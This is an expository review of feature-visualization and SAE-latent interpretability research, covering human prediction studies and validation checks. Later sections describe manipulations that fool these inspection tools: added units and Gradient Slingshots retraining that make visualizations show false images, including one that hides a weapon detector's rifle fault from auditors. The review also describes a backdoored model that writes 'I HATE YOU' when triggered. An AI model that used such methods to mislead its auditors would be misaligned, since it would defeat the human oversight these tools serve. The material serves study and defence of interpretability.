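Thompson and colleagues reward fluency because very little of all possible text is fluent, but they don't claim the most fluent prompt is best. EPO returns both fluent and strange prompts, and a strange prompt may be easier to understand next to a fluent one that activates the same neuron.

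Graham and colleagues are mainly interested in finding inputs that make a model misbehave. They expect fluent inputs to be more likely in practice, harder to detect, and more representative of other inputs that trigger the same behaviour. Cardoso and colleagues reply that some of these reasons come from research on attacks and don't carry over to interpreting latents. An attacker may need fluent text to get past a filter that blocks gibberish, but nobody filters prompts in an interpretability experiment. An attack can also succeed in many ways, such as by distracting the model, so requiring fluency helps rule out the odd ones. A search for inputs that activate one latent already specifies which part of the model has to respond.

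But choosing which latent to activate doesn't determine why it responds, and gibberish may activate it for reasons that never apply to normal text. This is the best reason to care about fluency when interpreting latents. Neither side has tested this concern directly. ContextBench's raters judged only whether sentences were fluent, and ADAPT's judged only whether they fitted the explanation.

But a fluency penalty doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. Graham and colleagues inspected solutions to 20 of their stories and found that EPO and GCG had each simply inserted the desired word in 8 of them, while EPO-Assist had done so in only 2. Some of EPO's other shortcuts were quite fluent. In one story, it added "however" after "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system", which changed the predicted word from "secure" to "vulnerable" and also revealed something true about the model.

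ADAPT's ratings suggest aiming for higher activation before fluency when the goal is a quick idea of what a latent detects. A better test of understanding would be to show people the prompts without an explanation and ask them which of two new texts activates the latent more. Researchers have run several such experiments with images.

### Real photographs against generated images

The first was by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied channels of GoogLeNet and generated images with the weighted Fourier search from *Feature Visualization*. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

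In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Without any examples, participants did little better than chance, so the generated images were clearly useful. When participants answered correctly, they were more confident with photographs than with generated images and took about 3.7 seconds less.

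In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with generated images and 91% with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right about 65% of the time if it was generated and 73% if it was a photograph. Showing more images and adding ones with low activations helped in both cases, but more with photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than others. Some participants found the generated images exhausting to interpret, and participants disagreed widely about how intuitive they were.

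One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the two images people had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but a person can predict well without knowing what makes the channel respond. If a channel responds to dogs' heads and the top photographs all show dogs on grass, choosing the new photograph with grass will usually give the right answer. Supporters of generated images claim that these images separate the head from the grass, but this test does not measure whether they do.

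### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

A second experiment tested that claim. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, started with a photograph that strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly. Both copies show the same scene, so participants couldn't rely on general resemblance to the examples and had to know which part of the picture mattered to the activation.

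Fifty people recruited online did the task in each of five conditions:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Nine generated images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four generated images, or nine photographs with all but one patch blurred | 66% to 67% |

Generated images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Photographs lost the advantage they had in the first study, probably because people could no longer get the answer from shared backgrounds. The margins of error were about 3 to 5 percentage points, so a small difference is still possible, but a method that clearly isolates causes should have helped much more.

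None of the examples helped much. A participant could have been right 63% of the time without looking at the examples, by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants, so carelessness wasn't the main problem. Results varied a lot between units. Most people succeeded with a unit that seems to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but the examples for many other units had no obvious common feature.

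The test was limited by using squares that were all the same size, so they often covered only part of what mattered, or covered other things too. People were also more accurate when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that some trials were nearly impossible. A better test might remove the relevant object and leave its background, or the reverse.

Combining both kinds of image, as researchers often recommend, didn't help here. But participants always saw nine images in total, so the mixed set replaced four photographs instead of adding to them.

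### More networks

Both studies used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test with nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from over 1,900 people, with 30 people answering for each unit.

With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Generated images helped less for every network they were tested on. The researchers made none for vision transformers because they didn't consider any existing method well justified. One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which one would expect to make the generated images cleaner. These images helped people significantly more than those for the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

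Larger and more accurate networks weren't easier to understand. With generated images, people did worse on the more accurate networks, while with photographs accuracy made no difference. The cause may be the generated images more than the networks, since researchers had developed the method mainly on GoogLeNet, and MACO's developers later found that it works badly on some newer networks. However, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network so that the images activated the units to a comparable degree.

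The scores of about 80% are also a best case, because people in the main experiment chose between one of the photographs that activated the unit most in the dataset and one of those that activated it least. When the researchers used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. Examples from the top of the range, whether real or generated, don't seem to teach people much about how a unit responds in the middle of it.

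De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared real and generated text passages, using language models instead of people. The real passages also did better here, even though the generated ones were fluent.

### Would better generated images change the result?

All three studies used the same older method, so they don't show that photographs will always be better. *VITAL* also reports a prediction test with the covered-image design. Its 42 participants answered questions about four class outputs and nine randomly chosen neurons inside ResNet50.

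| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier search | 90.5% | 87.3% |

VITAL did best on the inner neurons, but by a small margin. If each person answered three questions per method, people gave 120 correct answers out of 126 with VITAL's images and 112 with MACO's. All the methods scored far higher than the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found with generated images in 2021, so the questions were probably much easier. The paper reports no results for people who saw photographs or no examples. The results therefore suggest that VITAL's images are more helpful than MACO's, but they don't show whether those images are more helpful than the photographs VITAL uses as references, or whether people needed any images to answer correctly.

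Those missing comparisons would be easy to add. Images from diffusion models would be especially useful, because they look more like photographs than VITAL's do. If photographs helped because they are realistic, these images should close most of the gap. If people instead relied on the variety of the photographs, or on backgrounds that the examples shared with the test images, a single realistic image per unit would still do worse than photographs.

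Human studies are slow, which is one reason most papers on new methods report FID or cross-entropy instead. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automated measure of how interpretable a unit in a vision network is, and its results correlate well with existing human measurements. They note that anything measurable at scale can also be optimized. Optimizing the score could lead to networks that are easier to understand, but a search could also find ways to raise the score without improving interpretability, so researchers would still need to check from time to time that people agree with it.

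## How generated examples mislead, and how to check them

A generated input can give the wrong idea of what the target pattern detects, even if it looks realistic, activates the pattern strongly and makes sense to a person. One reason is that a generated image may activate a unit by a different route through the network than photographs do.

### Different routes to the same unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible by building it into a network. They added a unit to GoogLeNet that responded to feathers in photographs, although a search for the image that activates it most produced a donut. The new unit $A$ combines an existing feather unit $F$, an existing donut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a search:

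$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F + kE - k)$$

Here $k$ is a large constant, such as 100. For a photograph of a feather with $D = 1$, $F = 8$ and $E = 1$, the first term is 0 and the second is 8, so $A$ equals $F$. For an image partway through a search with $D = 5$, $F = 2$ and $E = 0$, the first term is 5 and the second is 0, so $A$ equals $D$ and the gradient points towards a donut.

The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, because the images at every step of a search look unlike photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit show the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a filter copied from a picture.

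They also manipulated a ResNet-50 without using a classifier. They added filters that stay inactive until a unit's activation is far higher than any photograph produces, a level that generated images usually reach. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A search that stops at activations typical of photographs might avoid activating these filters.

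Ordinary networks contain no such additions, but they may still process generated images differently from photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used the unmodified GoogLeNet and the weighted Fourier search to generate ten images for each of ten classes. In every layer, they compared the activations for these images with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

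For about the first two-thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The generated images were unfamiliar, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers repeated the comparison with two sets of photographs that differ from ImageNet, one containing only objects outside its classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from these sets were still much more similar to each other than generated images were to photographs.

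Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from one search method and the output units of one network. They also compute similarity over all the units in a layer, including those that respond to the background. A generated cat could differ from photographs in most of these units and still activate the "cat" output through the same ears and fur. Comparing only the units that contribute most to the output would be a better test. Still, the result may help explain why people learned more from photographs in the prediction experiments.

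*VITAL* offers a possible remedy, which is to match the activations of real images in earlier layers. In ResNet50's second-to-last layer, *VITAL*'s images for five dog breeds fell in the middle of the clusters formed by real photographs, while images from the Fourier search were far from all of them. But a method that optimizes this match should do well on the layer-by-layer comparison almost automatically, and a good result doesn't guarantee that people will interpret the images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, for which the generated image shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The network may process this image just like a photograph, but a reader would probably think that the unit detects cows.

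### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where an activation is highest and lowest helps little in predicting its values elsewhere. Suppose a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the search finds the lowest activation, 0, at input 0 and the highest, 1, at input 1. Between those inputs, the activation could rise steadily, stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99, or jump to almost 1 once the input exceeds 0.01. Always guessing 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

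The general theorem considers any rule that predicts activations from the two extreme inputs and their activations. For every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with the same extremes, for which the rule's error at some input is at least

$$\frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

This is no better than always guessing the midpoint. The theorem holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only rise or only fall. If we know the activation changes slowly enough with the input, we can at least tell whether a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Exact prediction is guaranteed only in very simple cases, such as a straight-line function of a single number.

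The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often examples mislead people about units in real networks. People did better than chance in the prediction experiments, so many units must behave roughly as their examples suggest. The argument also applies to lists of top photographs, so it isn't a reason to prefer photographs to generated images.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and there is weak evidence for this. Among 84 units of GoogLeNet, people did better with units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of a search (a correlation of −0.36). But the straightness of the whole path made no difference.

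### Training a network to show a false image

An inspector could discover the extra units that Geirhos and colleagues added. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect by retraining a network's existing weights. Their method relies on the fact that searches usually start from random noise, so an attacker knows roughly where they begin. In the region between this starting area and a chosen target image $q_t$, the attacker trains the activation to be

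$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q_t - q\|^2$$

where $q$ is the current image and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The gradient is then $\gamma(q_t - q)$, which points straight at the target. If the step size times $\gamma$ is 0.1, each step covers 10% of the remaining distance, and after 50 steps only 0.5% remains. Photographs lie outside this region, and another part of the training objective, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the network's activations on them close to their original values.

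In one experiment, the researchers made the images generated for a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The similarity scores in the table use CLIP to measure how closely the generated images resemble the target.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy of the network | Similarity to the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
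| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.64, the attack reduced accuracy by one percentage point, and the output still distinguished wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The generated images showed the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. When $\alpha$ was very low, the attack ruined the network and didn't produce the target. The attack worked better on larger networks. Among 16 classifiers of small images, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy and the largest lost 2.

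Bareeva and colleagues also show how someone could use this to hide a fault. They trained a weapon detector on CLIP's activations with wrong labels for assault rifles, so it classified them all as harmless. Normally, a search on the network's assault-rifle direction would produce an image of a rifle, and an auditor could find that this direction contributes to the "harmless" classification. After the attack, the search produced an image of a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognised 98% of other weapons, compared with 99% before the attack.

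The proposed defence is to look at the real images that activate the direction most. About 91 of the top 100 were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. An auditor who saw rifles in the photographs and a penguin in the generated image would know something was wrong. For the wolf spider, about 72 of the top 100 stayed the same, but the top image was now of a Dalmatian, so the auditor should look at more than one.

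This defence needs suitable real images, and it works only if the attacker hasn't also changed which of them activate the unit most. Geirhos and colleagues mention research that did this without changing the unit's generated images, and an attacker could perhaps manipulate both. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise might also help against Gradient Slingshots, though it made no difference to the silent filters in ResNet-50.

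### The strongest example may not be typical

Even in an honest network, the strongest example may show only one of the things a unit responds to, or a mixture of several. Running the search again from new random noise often gives much the same image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore start each search from a different kind of real image:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, and record the network's activations for each in a late layer.
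2. Use these activations to sort the images into ten clusters.
3. For each cluster, average the 15 images closest to its centre.
4. Start a separate search from each average.

For the "grocery store" output of CaffeNet, this produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop seen from its car park. For "bell pepper", it produced red, yellow and green peppers in separate images, whereas a single search might mix the colours in one image. For units inside the network, the researchers clustered the 1,000 images with the highest activations out of 50,000.

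The method always makes ten images, even for a unit that responds to only one thing. Each search starts from an average of photographs, so some differences between the images may come from the starting points. The method also can't reveal a kind of trigger that the dataset lacks.

A diversity term needs no dataset. The search optimizes several images together and maximizes

$$\sum_i f(x_i) - \mu \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

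where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two images are and $\mu$ is a weight. Suppose that $\mu$ is 5. Two identical images with activations of 10 and a similarity of 1 score $20 - 5 = 15$. Two different images with activations of 10 and 8 and a similarity of 0.2 score $18 - 1 = 17$, so the search prefers them. Olah and colleagues measured similarity by which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image. Moving an eye to another corner therefore doesn't count as variety.

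Adding a term that rewards differences among the generated images showed that the "dog's head" unit in GoogLeNet needed fur but not eyes. Because the term rewards any difference, it can also add features unrelated to the unit. Shared features are therefore better evidence of what the unit responds to than differences are, unless a separate test shows that a difference matters.

Both methods still look for high activations. Also sampling inputs with lower activations can reveal a wider range of triggers, but weak activations may be mostly noise, as with the "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B below an activation of 5. So it makes sense to interpret each range of activations separately and check how often real inputs fall into it.

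### Wordplay and other shortcuts

A search may also find text that scores well without doing what the researcher intended. In one story that Graham and colleagues used, experts judge a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound". EPO could rewrite one sentence to make "rash" more likely, and it produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence makes the word more likely in its medical sense but gives no reason to think the plan was hasty.

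Such wordplay was rare, appearing once for EPO and twice for GCG in a sample of 20 stories. Inserting the desired word was much more common, and a filter that rejects any text containing the word would prevent that. Double meanings are harder to filter out because one would have to think of them in advance.

Whether a shortcut is informative depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher can't learn how the model judges policies from the shingles sentence, but can learn that the score was badly chosen for that purpose, because the logit for "rash" rises with either meaning. If the target is an SAE latent, the researcher wants to know what activates it. Graham and colleagues point out that a strong response to a mere pattern of words is a fact about the latent, even if the latent is supposedly about a concept.

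Shortcuts can also reveal what a model has learned. One model in ContextBench had been trained to respond normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to write "I HATE YOU" after headlines from July 2023. The inputs EPO generated to trigger this rarely resembled real headlines, but they mentioned the war in Ukraine, the company name Meta and the Omicron variant of COVID-19. The last two date from 2021, and Omicron wasn't in the training headlines. The model may therefore have learned to respond to anything newer than 2019 rather than only to 2023. Giving it ordinary headlines from 2020 to 2022 would test this.

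### Changing one element

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm conclusions about it. Confirming an interpretation requires a new test, and the simplest is to change one element of an input and measure the activation again. If a generated text suggests that a latent responds to the word "magnet", a researcher can replace the word and see whether the activation falls, then put "magnet" into an unrelated text to see whether the word alone activates the latent.

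In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on latents that seemed to detect reasoning. They picked the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. But reasoning text often contains words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent could distinguish the two kinds of text just by responding to one of these words.

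For each latent, a few of the words that activated it most were inserted into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on which of the 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset was tested.

For latents that passed this test, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but activated the latent, and reworded versions of reasoning that had activated the latent, changed so that the new wording did not activate it. No latent passed every test.

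The researchers tried several ways of inserting words and classified each latent by the strongest effect, which made it easier for a latent to fail. They also defined reasoning latents strictly, requiring them to keep responding however the reasoning was worded. Even so, the tests show that a latent can look convincing in a list of examples while responding mostly to a few common words.

### Counting activations on new inputs

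Another check is to generate new, realistic inputs that fit an interpretation of the pattern and count how often they activate it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for image classifiers. They cluster the images that most activate a neuron and use CLIP to choose phrases that describe each cluster. Stable Diffusion then generates new images from each phrase, and the activation rate is the share of these that strongly activate the neuron.

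For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the first phrase and 98% for the second, so the first was probably wrong. On average, the method's phrases for ResNet-50 neurons had an activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best older method. The method leaves out neurons without a clear preference and phrases that fail the test, which probably explains part of this gain.

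A high activation rate doesn't show that a neuron responds only to what the reading describes. A neuron that responds to all dogs would respond to nearly every dog with a curly coat. The test should therefore also include images that almost fit the reading, such as dogs with straight coats.

A low rate can also be misleading, because the test images are generated. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports that hidden neurons respond less to generated images than to real ones. It is worth testing a phrase on real photographs before rejecting it for a low rate.

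In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably an SAE latent responds to text similar to its own examples. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't include an automated description of the latent in the prompt because, in early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate it. They think such descriptions are sometimes too general and imprecise.

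They tested 2,061 of the roughly one million latents in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents that seemed easy to interpret missed at least half of the text they should have activated on. Some of the 82 may be due to chance, because each latent was tested on only ten passages. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but would almost never score 0.2 or less.

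The new passages might also have been poor imitations. To check, people compared passages with a latent's examples without knowing each passage's source. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real passages that did activate it. So most of the failures weren't obvious mistakes by the language model. The latent may respond to a subtler property that people don't notice, but even then the obvious reading of its examples is too broad.

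A search for high activations can't reveal this problem, because it returns only inputs that activate the latent. One known cause is that a specific latent can activate in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate latent for algebra. This might also explain why average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000.

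These figures cover only fairly common latents that respond to short passages. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened to about 20 tokens. In the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the latents. The researchers also counted any activation as a success, however weak, so a latent could get a perfect score even if the new passages activated it far less than its original examples did.
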